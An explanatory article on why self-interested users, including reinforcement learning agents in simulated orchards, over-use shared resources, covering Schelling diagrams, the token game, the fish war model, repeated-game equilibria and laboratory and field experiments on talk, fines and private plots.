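# Over-use of shared resources by reinforcement learning agents

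## The prediction that self-interested agents take rather than hold back

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use and that is costly to fence off, and whatever one user takes leaves less for everyone else. Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are the usual examples. Economists have predicted since the 1950s that self-interested users will take too much from such a resource, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back. More recently, computer scientists have tested this prediction on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them more reward. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) tested it with agents that collect apples in a simulated orchard.

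They started from a strong version of the prediction, that "the choice to appropriate is typically dominant over the choice to show restraint". To appropriate is to take units of the resource for oneself, and to show restraint is to leave units untaken so that the resource can renew itself. A choice is dominant if it gives an agent a better outcome than the alternative whatever the others do. They reason that an agent that holds back gains nothing by it and is still harmed by what the others take. They add that this is true whatever the state of the resource, and that even an agent that understood the problem could not escape it by changing its own behaviour alone.

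Researchers also write that an agent "prefers" to take, which means only that taking has the higher expected reward for that agent. "Self-interested" likewise just means that the agent learns only from its own reward.

### Stock and flow

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom distinguishes a resource's stock from its flow in the chapter *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* of *Governing the Commons* (1990). The stock is the amount of the resource that exists, and the flow is the new units that the stock yields in each period. In a lake, the stock is the fish, and the flow is what the fish population adds in a year. If the lake holds 1,000 tons of fish and adds 100 tons a year, boats can catch a total of 100 tons a year indefinitely. If they catch 150, the stock shrinks. Once it is small enough, it also produces fewer young, which reduces the catch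 the lake can sustain the next year.

It is hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, and each person's use leaves less for others. A fish caught by one boat, for example, is no longer available to the rest. A weather forecast is also hard to keep from people, but one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Ostrom's chapter counts mainframe computers and parking garages as common-pool resources because people share the system and use up its units.

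In a fishery, the incentive to over-use arises because a boat that lands an extra ton of fish keeps all of it, while the whole fleet shares the damage to later catches. According to Perolat and colleagues, each user keeps taking as long as its gain from one more unit exceeds its own share of the damage.

### Where the idea comes from

*Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces the modern theory to fieldwork by the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon, who surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in 1951. Landings had not risen in years, though the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. Gordon's explanation was that newcomers join if the average catch per boat covers the cost of fishing, and ignore the fact that one more boat lowers everyone else's catch. Boats therefore keep arriving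 until the surplus of revenue over cost, which economists call rent, is gone. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries was this loss of rent. His theory therefore predicts waste even if the fish do not disappear.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) predicted that herdsmen sharing an open pasture would ruin it. A herdsman who adds one animal gains nearly +1, because he keeps all the proceeds, but loses only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the effects of overgrazing. He therefore keeps adding animals, as does everyone else, and Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." But if there are five herdsmen and an extra animal brings a gain of 1 and total damage of exactly 1, its owner nets 0.8 and the group as a whole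 nets zero. The group loses only if the total damage is larger than the gain, and Hardin's numbers don't establish that it is.

Neither Hardin nor Gordon was the first to worry about the over-use of shared resources. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin credited Lloyd's lectures from the 1830s but did not mention Gordon.

Ostrom and other field researchers contradicted the bleakest form of this prediction by documenting communities that manage shared resources well. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, treats Hardin's outcome as a special case that occurs only under certain conditions. It also reports a basic objection to his pasture example, which is that he confused open access, where no rules limit entry or use, with common property, where a group owns the resource and usually has many rules.

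### Games, policies and learners

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If taking is dominant for every agent, then everybody taking is a Nash equilibrium. But everybody taking can also be a Nash equilibrium when taking is not dominant, and much of the confusion about the commons comes from overlooking this. In a social dilemma, individually rewarding choices leave everyone worse off than joint restraint would.

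These ideas come from games in which each player chooses once. An orchard changes over time, so researchers model it as a Markov game. At every step the game is in some state, such as the positions of all the apples and agents, and each agent chooses an action. The agents' actions together determine the next state, with some element of chance, and each agent receives its own reward, such as 1 for an apple. An agent may see only part of the state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

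Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r^i_t\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Perolat and colleagues used 0.99 by default. At that value, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9, it would count for less than 0.00003, so an agent would have almost no reason to care whether any trees still had apples by then.

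Their agents learned independently. Each improved its own policy from its own observations and rewards, and treated the others as part of the environment. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much discounted reward will follow from each possible action. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. Learning this way is difficult because the other agents are also learning, so each agent's environment keeps changing.

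### Reading a Schelling diagram

The economist Thomas Schelling devised a simple way to graph choices like these. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he considered people who all face the same either-or choice, where the payoff to each option depends only on how many others choose each way. The hockey players in the title, for example, went without helmets because the others did, though they knew it was foolish. A Schelling diagram has a line for each option, which plots its payoff against the number of other people who choose one particular option.

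In this example, five boats fish a lake, and each can hold back or over-fish. If all five hold back, each lands 6 tons over the next few years. A boat that over-fishes lands 3 extra tons but thins the stock, so every boat, itself included, later loses 1 ton. This is the gradual lake, where the damage grows with each boat that over-fishes. On a second, fragile lake, a single over-fishing boat is enough to destroy the breeding stock, and then boats that over-fished end up with 4 tons and boats that held back with 2. The table gives the payoff to one boat, in tons.

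| Number of the other four boats that hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual lake: this boat holds back | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradual lake: this boat over-fishes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Fragile lake: this boat holds back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fragile lake: this boat over-fishes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On the gradual lake, the over-fishing line is 2 tons above the restraint line all the way across. Over-fishing is therefore the dominant choice, because a boat catches more that way however many others hold back. Both lines rise to the right because each boat that holds back helps all the others. A boat that switches to restraint loses 2 tons and adds 1 ton to the catch of each of the other four. The dilemma is that each boat gains by over-fishing, yet each gets only 4 tons when all over-fish (the left end of the over-fishing line), compared with 6 when all hold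 back (the right end of the restraint line).

By the same numbers, the 2017 wording is a little too strong, because a boat that holds back does benefit. It avoids 1 ton of later loss, a fifth of the damage it prevents, but this is less than the 3 tons it gives up. A lone boat that bore all 5 tons of the damage would hold back out of self-interest.

Partial cooperation can also benefit those who cooperate. If four boats commit to holding back and the fifth does not, the four get 5 tons each, more than the 4 they would get if everyone over-fished. The fifth gets 8, which the others will presumably resent. The size of the smallest group that can gain in this way is central to Schelling's analysis. He also pointed out that full restraint is not always best for the group. For example, a whaling quota can be so strict that the fleet as a whole does better if a few ships ignore it.

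On the fragile lake, a boat's best choice depends on what the other four do. If even one of them over-fishes, this boat does better by over-fishing too, catching 4 tons instead of 2. If all four hold back, it does better by holding back, catching 6 tons instead of 4. So there are two equilibria, one where every boat over-fishes and one where none does. The boats can get stuck over-fishing, but it isn't a dominant strategy, and a boat that could trust the others to hold back would have no reason to over-fish. Dietz and colleagues describe the economist Runge's argument that villagers who expect to live side by side for generations often face a problem of this second kind.

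*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines a social dilemma for Markov games in a way that covers both lakes. Each agent must get more reward when all hold back than when all over-use the resource, and more than when it alone holds back. At least one of two temptations must also exist. "Fear" means that over-use yields more reward than restraint when few others hold back, and "greed" means that it yields more when most others do. The gradual lake has both temptations, while the fragile lake has only fear.

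### Three readings of the prediction

The claim that self-interested agents over-use a commons can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

*Over-use is an equilibrium.* If everyone else is over-using the resource, no agent gains by stopping alone. This is the weakest reading of the prediction, and it is true of both lakes. It leaves open whether a better equilibrium exists. If the resource renews itself over time, whether over-use is an equilibrium at all depends on how much weight the agents give to the future. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Gordon's and Hardin's accounts, in which depletion is the rational equilibrium, with its own model of a shared energy reserve. In that model, users who each maximise only their own benefit sustain the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 and run it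 down only when they give later benefits less weight.

*Over-use is dominant.* Perolat and colleagues made this claim in 2017, but they offer less support for it than their word "typically" suggests. They cite Schelling's paper, which includes dominance in its definition of the many-person prisoner's dilemma. Schelling went on to draw payoff lines that cross, which means neither choice is dominant, and called the dilemma "a special, but not very special, subclass" of the problems that need enforcement. He did not estimate how common it is. The Schelling diagrams that Perolat and colleagues measured in their orchard compare other pairs of policies, chiefly agents that do or do not use a beam to remove rivals temporarily.

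*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) later made the relevant comparison in *Commons Harvest*, a benchmark version of the orchard. It reports a Schelling diagram in which the over-using policy earns more reward however many co-players cooperate. This is evidence of dominance, but only between two fixed policies. The diagram leaves out the enormous number of other policies that a Markov game allows, including those that respond to what the other agents have just done.

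The omission matters even in the simplest case. In a single round of the two-player prisoner's dilemma, defecting (the counterpart of over-use) is dominant. But if the players repeat the game and remember the previous round, there are three possible equilibria, according to *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026). In the first, both players always defect. In the second, each cooperates only if both cooperated last time. In the third, "win-stay, lose-shift", each cooperates whenever both made the same choice last time, so the pair can recover after a lapse.

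*Learners end up over-using the resource.* This claim is about the learning process, and neither of the other readings settles whether it is true. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that a Q-learner will find its best response to opponents with fixed behaviour, but convergence is not guaranteed when all the agents are learning at once. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, simple Q-learners with no memory of past rounds could cooperate most of the time, even though defecting was the dominant strategy.

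This happens because the learners' estimates go out of date. Each learner keeps one estimate per action and updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. While both cooperate, an occasional random defection brings a high reward, so one learner soon switches to defecting and the other follows. Both then get low rewards, and their estimates for defecting fall. Because they seldom cooperate now, their estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the higher rewards from when both cooperated. Both therefore go back to cooperating, and the cycle repeats. Algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed don't show this effect and learn to defect.

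Learners that remember the previous round can also come to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain starting conditions, they move from always defecting to the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift and remain there. The proof covers learners that never explore. Meylahn and Schäfer studied learners that never stop exploring and so never settle permanently on a strategy. They found that, for some payoffs and learning settings, the pair still spends most of its time in cooperative strategies.

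All of these results come from games with two players, two actions and no stock that can run out, so they are weak evidence of how often learners would avoid depleting a fishery. They do show that knowing the dominant choice in each round is not enough to predict what learners will do. In the 2017 orchard simulation, agents first learned to strip the trees, but after they learned to remove one another, they kept the trees producing fruit.

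## Two economic models that produce the prediction

Economists usually derive over-use from self-interest with one of two kinds of model. In the simpler kind, users simultaneously make a single decision about how much effort to put into a shared resource, and each unit of effort yields less as total effort rises. In the other kind, the resource is a stock that regrows between seasons, so what users leave now affects what they can take later. In both, over-use is a Nash equilibrium but not a dominant choice, though it can look dominant if the model is reduced to two options per user.

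### The token game

*Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, 1990) reports experiments on the simpler kind. Each of eight people gets 10 tokens in some sessions and 25 in others, and divides them between two accounts. A token in the safe account earns 5 cents. The shared account works like a fishing ground. If the group puts in X tokens, it earns a total of 23X − 0.25X² cents, which is divided in proportion to the tokens each person put in. *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) restates these parameters in its own analysis of the game, and EconPort's student handbook page *Investment Game* gives the same ones.

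The average return on a token in the shared account is therefore 23 − 0.25X cents. It starts near 23 and drops by a quarter of a cent with every token that anyone adds. If user $i$ has $e$ tokens and puts $x_i$ of them into the shared account, that user earns

$$\pi_i = 5(e - x_i) + \frac{x_i}{X}\left(23X - 0.25X^2\right) = 5e + x_i\,(18 - 0.25X)$$

The $5e$ is what the user would get by playing safe. The rest is surplus, the gain from having a fishing ground at all.

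The group's surplus is X(18 − 0.25X), which reaches its maximum of 324 cents at X = 36, or 4.5 tokens each.

To find the equilibrium, take one user and write O for the tokens that the other seven put in. One more token changes this user's surplus by 18 − 0.25O − 0.5$x_i$, so the user should go on adding tokens until that expression reaches zero:

$$x_i = 36 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,O$$

If all eight put in the same amount $x$, then O = 7$x$, and the equation becomes $x$ = 36 − 3.5$x$. The solution is 8 tokens each, 64 in all. Each user then gains 16 cents of surplus instead of 40.5. The group gets 128 of a possible 324 cents, or 39.5%.

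The eight users put 64 tokens into the shared account, 28 more than the best total of 36. Those 28 tokens would have earned 140 cents in the safe account. In the shared account, they reduce the yield from 504 cents to 448.

At 64 tokens, no single user can gain by investing less in the shared resource. An extra token would earn 2 cents more there than in the safe account, but it would also lower the return on each of the 64 tokens already invested by a quarter of a cent. The user who adds it owns 8 of those tokens and loses 2 cents on them, which cancels the gain, while the other seven users together lose 14 cents.

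With $n$ users instead of eight, the same steps give 72/($n$ + 1) tokens each, and the users keep 4$n$/($n$ + 1)² of the maximum surplus. Two users keep 89% and a hundred keep about 4%. As the number of users grows, the total approaches 72 tokens, where the average return on a shared token falls to 5 cents and the surplus is zero, as in Gordon's fishery. Eight users stop short of 72 because each owns enough of the tokens to bear some of the damage.

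The shared account in this game is as productive in the last round as in the first, so "over-use" means only that people waste effort. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* distinguishes such problems, which concern how users share the flow from a resource, from those in which what users take today reduces the stock.

### Why taking more is not dominant here

Over-use is an equilibrium in the token game, and the only one if all the users are selfish, but it isn't dominant. Under the best-reply formula, a user with enough tokens does best to put in about 20 if the other seven hold back and put in 31.5 between them, 8 if they put in 56, and none if they put in 72 or more. The best amount falls as the others put in more, so no single amount is best whatever they do.

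Schelling worked with games in which each person has just two options, and in those games the answer can differ. The table gives one user's surplus, in cents, in two versions of the token game reduced to two options. In the first, every user chooses between 4.5 tokens and 8. In the second, every user chooses between 4.5 and 10, which is all the tokens a user has in the 10-token sessions.

| Number of the other seven who put in 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
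|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 or 8: this user puts in 4.5 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 24.8 | 40.5 |
| 4.5 or 8: this user puts in 8 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 65.0 |
| 4.5 or 10: this user puts in 4.5 | −2.8 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 40.5 |
| 4.5 or 10: this user puts in 10 | −20.0 | 7.5 | 21.3 | 76.3 |

If the options are 4.5 and 8, each user does better by taking 8 whatever the others do, so the game is a standard many-person prisoner's dilemma. If the options are 4.5 and 10, the payoff lines cross. A user does better by taking 10 if at least three of the others take 4.5, and by taking 4.5 otherwise. In equilibrium, five users take 10 and three take 4.5, for a total of 63.5 tokens. Schelling found a stable equilibrium where such lines cross, and pointed out that it can't be the best outcome for the group while both lines still slope upwards.

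Both versions use payoffs from the same game, so whether over-use is dominant depends on which second option the diagram includes.

*The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* has an even smaller example. Two boats choose between two fishing spots, and if they pick the same one they split its catch. If the spots are worth 10 and 4, each boat should go to the better spot whatever the other does, since even half of 10 beats 4. If the poorer spot is worth 6 instead, a boat that expects the other at the good spot should go to the poorer one, so choosing the good spot is no longer a dominant strategy. In one equilibrium, both boats choose at random and go to the good spot seven times in eight. They earn about 5.6 each on average, while taking turns at the good spot would give them 8.

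In the token game, the size of the smallest group that can gain by holding back depends heavily on how the other users respond. If outsiders stay at 8 tokens, two users who cut back to 4.5 each gain slightly, earning 16.9 cents each instead of 16. But if outsiders choose their own best reply, they take more as the group takes less, and the smallest group that gains is six. With 25 tokens each, two outsiders facing six restrained users would put in 15 each. The six would still earn 16.9 cents each, and the outsiders would earn 56. If only five users held back, they would earn less than if they had not tried. *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, by Schmitt, Swope and Walker, reports experiments with the same division, in which six people could talk to one another and two could not take part, and lists the outsiders' reaction among the problems that threaten such agreements.

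All of this assumes that users are selfish. Falk and colleagues asked what changes if some people dislike being better or worse off than the rest of the group. Such people use less when others use less, so if all eight users are like this, there can be equilibria with fewer than 64 tokens. But a single selfish user rules out every equilibrium in which all eight take the same reduced amount, and if a quarter of people are purely selfish, only about one in ten random groups of eight has no selfish member. Unequal equilibria with less over-use need at least five unselfish users, who must mind being ahead of others fairly strongly compared with how much they mind being behind.

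### The great fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) brings the fish stock back into the analysis. Levhari and Mirman had international disputes over fishing rights in mind. In their model, two countries fish the same waters, and each takes account of the other's catch and of how both catches affect the fish population.

A season begins with a fish stock $x$, measured so that an unfished population settles at 1. Fishing leaves an amount $y$ in the water, which grows to $y^{\alpha}$ by the next season, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a leftover stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5. Each country values its catch by the logarithm, so a 1% larger catch is worth the same whether the catch is big or small. It weights later seasons by a discount factor $\gamma$.

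Start with a sole owner who leaves a fraction $s$ of the stock every season, and suppose this owner leaves 1% more fish just once. The next season's stock is then $\alpha$% larger, the one after that $\alpha^2$% larger, and so on, and the catches grow in step. Discounted and added up, the gain is $\alpha\gamma + (\alpha\gamma)^2 + \dots$, or $\alpha\gamma/(1-\alpha\gamma)$ per cent of a catch. The cost is a smaller catch now. Since the owner leaves $s$ and catches $1-s$, 1% of the leftover fish amounts to $s/(1-s)$ per cent of the catch. At the best $s$ the gain equals the cost:

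$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \alpha\gamma$$

This is also the fraction that several countries would leave if they planned together and split the catch equally.

Now let $n$ users fish separately. Each catches only $(1-s)/n$ of the stock, so for any one of them, leaving the same extra fish costs $n$ times as large a part of its own catch. The gain to that user is the same as before, because next season everybody takes their usual fraction of a slightly larger stock. The condition becomes

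$$\frac{n\,s}{1-s} = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{n-(n-1)\alpha\gamma}$$

With $n$ users, the ratio of fish left to fish caught is $1/n$ of what it would be with a sole owner. Levhari and Mirman's game had two participants. *Fish Wars* extends it to any number of participants, and to coalitions and leaders.

The table gives the fraction of the stock that users leave when $\alpha$ is 0.5. At this value of $\alpha$, the stock settles at that same fraction of its unfished level.

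| Discount factor | 1 user | 2 users | 12 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.027 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.311 | 0.070 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.077 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, twelve users together take 93% of the fish each season and hold the stock at 7% of its natural level. A sole owner takes 52.5% and holds the stock at 47.5%. Because their stock is so much smaller, the twelve users together catch only about a quarter as much each season as the sole owner.

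Greater patience raises the stock in every column but doesn't close the gap between columns. A user who cares about the distant future as much as the present still has to share the benefit of any fish it spares with everyone else, and the ratio of fish left to fish caught is lower by a factor of $n$ at every discount factor. So a finding that patient users keep a resource going, like the earlier one for the shared energy reserve, doesn't show that they use it well, because a stock can last forever at 7% of its natural level.

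As in the token game, over-use is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. A user whose rivals always take a fixed fraction of the stock is in effect the sole owner of the remainder, and should leave $\alpha\gamma$ of it. Suppose there are two users with a discount factor of 0.95. If one sticks to its half of the joint plan and catches 26% of the stock, the other does best by catching 39%. In equilibrium they catch 34% each. If one catches 80%, the other's best reply is to catch only 10.5%, far less than under the joint plan.

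### Why the fish never run out

In the fish war, the assumptions guarantee that some stock always survives, however many users there are. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the smaller the leftover stock, the faster it multiplies. In the twelve-user case, the users leave less than half a per cent of the natural population in the water, and by the next season it has grown fourteenfold. The logarithm also makes a season without any catch infinitely bad, so no user would ever choose to finish off the stock. A model like this can therefore be used to predict how far users run a resource down, but not whether they would destroy it.

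Other models allow worse outcomes. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that in a standard model of a renewable resource, harvesting as hard as possible is an equilibrium once there are enough users. In *Harvesting the Commons*, Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger find that an unmanaged commons has a tipping point. It can survive a limited number of users relative to the cost of harvesting, and a more productive ecosystem can support more of them. But the resource can go to ruin if the number of users exceeds that limit, harvesting suddenly becomes cheaper, or productivity crashes.

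### Equilibria in which users hold back

In the fish war equilibrium above, each user takes a constant fraction of the current stock. This equilibrium is Markov-perfect, which means that every user's policy depends only on the current state and is a best reply from any state the game could reach. Users with no memory of one another's past behaviour may not always end up in an equilibrium like this one.

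Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, showed that users whose policies depend only on the current stock need not over-use it. They characterised all the Markov-perfect equilibria of games like Levhari and Mirman's and found that some involve no over-use. In one of their examples the users even take too little. This can happen without memory because users can respond to the level of the stock. Suppose everybody fishes lightly while the stock is above some level and heavily once it drops below. Then each user has a selfish reason not to push it below that level, since doing so would set off heavy fishing by everyone. Dutta and Sundaram still found that every one of these equilibria is inefficient, including those without over-use, because the users get less than they could have had. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* describes infinitely many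 equilibria. All of them eventually lead to over-use, but some first keep the stock as close as you like to the efficient level for as long as you like.

If users can also react to what others did in the past, the prediction weakens a good deal further. Suppose the eight users of the token game expect to play round after round, with no known last round, and agree to put in 4.5 tokens each. If anybody puts in more, all of them go to 8 tokens for good. Someone who keeps the agreement gains 40.5 cents a round. Someone who breaks it can put in about 20 tokens and gain 102.5 cents once, followed by 16 cents in every later round. Keeping it pays if

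$$40.5 \;\geq\; (1-\gamma)\,102.5 + \gamma\,16$$

which holds when the discount factor is at least 0.72. In the 10-token sessions a cheat can't take as much, and 0.59 is enough. The threat is believable because 8 tokens each is an equilibrium anyway, so nobody has to act against their own interest to carry it out. If the users know which round is the last, though, the scheme falls apart. There is nothing left to protect in the last round, so everyone plays 8 tokens, and then there is nothing to protect in the round before that either, and so on back to the start.

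The same kind of threat works in the fish war. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) analysed when credible retaliation can enforce cooperation among users who meet repeatedly, and *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) gave conditions under which strategies that depend on past play leave no way to make one user better off without hurting another. For $\alpha$ = 0.5, suppose that users follow the joint plan until someone exceeds their share, and then revert forever to the constant-fraction equilibrium. Two users can sustain the plan at any discount factor above about 0.55, and twelve at any above about 0.62. At a discount factor of 0.95, the twelve-user fishery therefore has one equilibrium with the stock at 7% of its natural level and another with the stock at 47.5%. Patience allows a threat to hold users at the better equilibrium, but isn't enough to move them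 there from the worse one.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. In a repeated game, a wide range of outcomes, including restraint, can be equilibria if the players care enough about the future. The theorems don't determine which outcome the players will reach, and mutual over-use is still possible. They also depend on conditions that a real fishery may not meet. Users have to find out that somebody has cheated, and *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* addresses the case where they can't watch one another. Once a punishment has begun, everybody would also gain by calling it off and going back to the joint plan. If potential cheats expect that, the threat is much less of a deterrent. Cave worked out which agreements would survive such renegotiation.

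### A sole owner can deplete a resource too

Even a sole owner, so far the standard of good management, may have reason to wipe out a stock if it grows slowly enough, as the mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973. Suppose each fish caught brings the same profit, however many the owner catches and however few remain. At a yearly growth rate of $g$, a fish left in the water becomes $1+g$ fish next year, which are worth $\gamma(1+g)$ fish today, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If that is less than 1, the owner does best to catch everything now. This applies to stocks that grow by less than about 5.3% a year with a discount factor of 0.95, and less than about 1% with 0.99. Clark's example was the blue whale, whose population grows more slowly than money could if invested elsewhere.

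This result depends heavily on constant profit. Fish usually become harder to find as they become scarcer, and if the last ones cost more to catch than they sell for, even an impatient owner will leave them alone. But Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, let the benefit from the harvest vary with its size and still found two sets of conditions under which a sole owner does best to take everything. In the first, the discount rate is higher than the population's maximum growth rate and the starting stock is small. In the second, the population needs some minimum size to survive, and if the starting stock is small enough, extinction is the most profitable course at any discount rate.

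An empty lake is therefore weak evidence of a tragedy of the commons. To show that sharing caused the depletion, one would need to know how many fish a single owner with the same discount factor and fish population would have left.

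## How people manage shared resources in experiments and in the field

In a laboratory, researchers can measure how much people lose by sharing a resource, because they design the resource and can calculate the best possible harvest. Walker and colleagues did this with the token game, in which the group of eight does best by putting a total of 36 tokens in the shared account, but the selfish equilibrium is 64.

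### The token game without talk

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) summarises these sessions and later ones that allowed talk and fines. Participants in the earlier sessions had played before, knew the payoff formula and had tables showing the results of different choices. They played 20 to 30 rounds without talking, and after each round they learned how much the group had put in, but not how much each person had.

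Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 37% of the maximum surplus, close to the 39.5% that selfish users would get at equilibrium. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each earned −3%, so they would have done slightly better by not using the shared account. By the payoff formula, a steady total of about 72.5 tokens in the shared account would give the same result. An unlimited number of selfish users would put in roughly that total, but these groups had only eight people.

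Even in the 10-token groups, the equilibrium predicted the total much better than it predicted what each person did. Individuals rarely put in the predicted 8 tokens. They put in more and more until the yield fell sharply, then cut back, and started again once it recovered. Ostrom knew of no game-theoretic explanation for these cycles, or for the large gap between the 10-token and 25-token groups. The gap may arise partly because people with more tokens can overshoot further. A group of eight can put in at most 80 tokens if each person has 10, but 200 if each has 25.

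Ostrom also describes a simulation in which Deadman (1997) programmed artificial agents with rules of thumb like the ones people seemed to use. The agents produced the same cycles, and they ended up near the equilibrium with 10 tokens and near zero surplus with 25. So a group can end up near a Nash equilibrium even if nobody in it is working out a best reply, and a total of about 64 tokens is poor evidence that people were reasoning selfishly.

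Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, tested a version of the game in which people could destroy the shared resource. When equilibrium play carried a significant risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly. Another version also had a completely safe equilibrium that gave close to the best possible return. Groups didn't settle on it, which suggests that people may fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists, as it does on the fragile lake described earlier.

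### Talk, fines, and both together

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting people in the token game make agreements, fine one another, or do both.

Game theory predicts that talk won't help in the token game. Each person does best by breaking a promise of restraint while the others keep theirs, so a promise gives the others no reason to expect restraint. Talk should help more on the fragile lake, where holding back is also an equilibrium. In the token game experiment, people played ten rounds in silence and then met face to face before each later round. They still made their decisions privately and learned only the total.

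Talking helped a great deal. The 10-token groups got close to 100% of the maximum, and people broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. The 25-token groups, where cheating paid more, averaged 62% and broke their agreements 13% of the time. When total investment was too high, the group scolded the unknown cheat. Remarks such as "Some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often got that person to keep to the agreement again.

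To test fines, the researchers gave each participant 25 tokens and showed everyone what each person had put in. A participant could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from somebody else. A purely selfish player would never do this in a game with a fixed end, because the payer bears the cost and everybody shares any benefit. Participants often did it anyway, especially when the fee was low compared with the fine. Gross returns rose to 39% of the maximum, but the fees and fines cancelled out the gain. Some people who were fined for over-using the resource took revenge on those who had put in the least, whom they suspected of fining them.

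| Rules of the session | Tokens each | Share of maximum surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fines, no talk | 25 | 39%, with the gain lost to fees and fines |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 25 | 93% |

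The last row comes from six groups of experienced players, who could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups agreed on a plan and a level of fines, and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The two groups that didn't agree averaged 56% of the maximum, with a defection rate of 42%. The sample is small, and because the groups chose whether to have fines, those that agreed on them might well have cooperated without them.

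People also kept their agreements going without the threat of permanent over-use that deters cheating in the theory of repeated games. When someone cheated, the 10-token groups complained but kept cooperating. With eight people each breaking the agreement about 5% of the time, at least one would do so in roughly a third of rounds, so cooperation would have lasted about three rounds if the groups had carried out such a threat.

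Talk doesn't always work. In *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, Buckley, Mestelman and Muller (2014) compare the 1992 results with a later twelve-person version, in which non-binding talk did not move groups away from the equilibrium. They conjecture that the framing of the sessions led participants to think about the problem differently. The number of people also differed, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

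### Foraging on a screen

People using a real shared resource decide where to go, how fast to work and what to leave behind while others do the same, rather than choosing a number of tokens once a round. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, built a computer game with these features. Five people moved around a grid of 20 by 50 cells and collected green tokens worth a cent each. An empty cell could grow a new token only if some of its neighbours had one, and more neighbours with tokens made this more likely. A bare patch could therefore recover only from its edges, and a completely bare grid stayed bare.

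In the first round, all 33 groups took every token on the screen. This took them 82 seconds on average and left them with nothing to collect for about three minutes. Each person collected about 180 tokens, but could have collected about 540 by taking two a second and keeping the screen half full. Participants had already watched tokens regrow in a practice round, and those who came back for another experiment did much the same thing, so confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation.

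In the second round, nine groups had to divide the screen into five private plots. In another twenty groups, people could vote for plots by paying 50 tokens, and the change went ahead if at least three of the five paid. Nine of these twenty groups adopted the plots. People could still take tokens from someone else's plot, but the computer had a 10% chance of catching and fining them for each theft.

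With plots, the tokens lasted for most of the round. People in groups that voted for plots collected 278 tokens each, compared with 178 in groups that voted against them. People in groups that had plots forced on them collected 289 each, which was not significantly different from 278. So in this experiment, having plots mattered much more than having voted for them. Neither kind of group with plots came near the 660 tokens per person that good management could have produced in that round.

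The enforcement was weak enough that a selfish player would have stolen. The fine for a first offence was 5 tokens, so each stolen token brought an expected gain of half a token until the computer caught the thief. Yet 30% of participants never stole, and the average amount stolen was only about 16 tokens per person. People mostly stole from just across the border, and more so when the neighbour's plot was fuller than their own.

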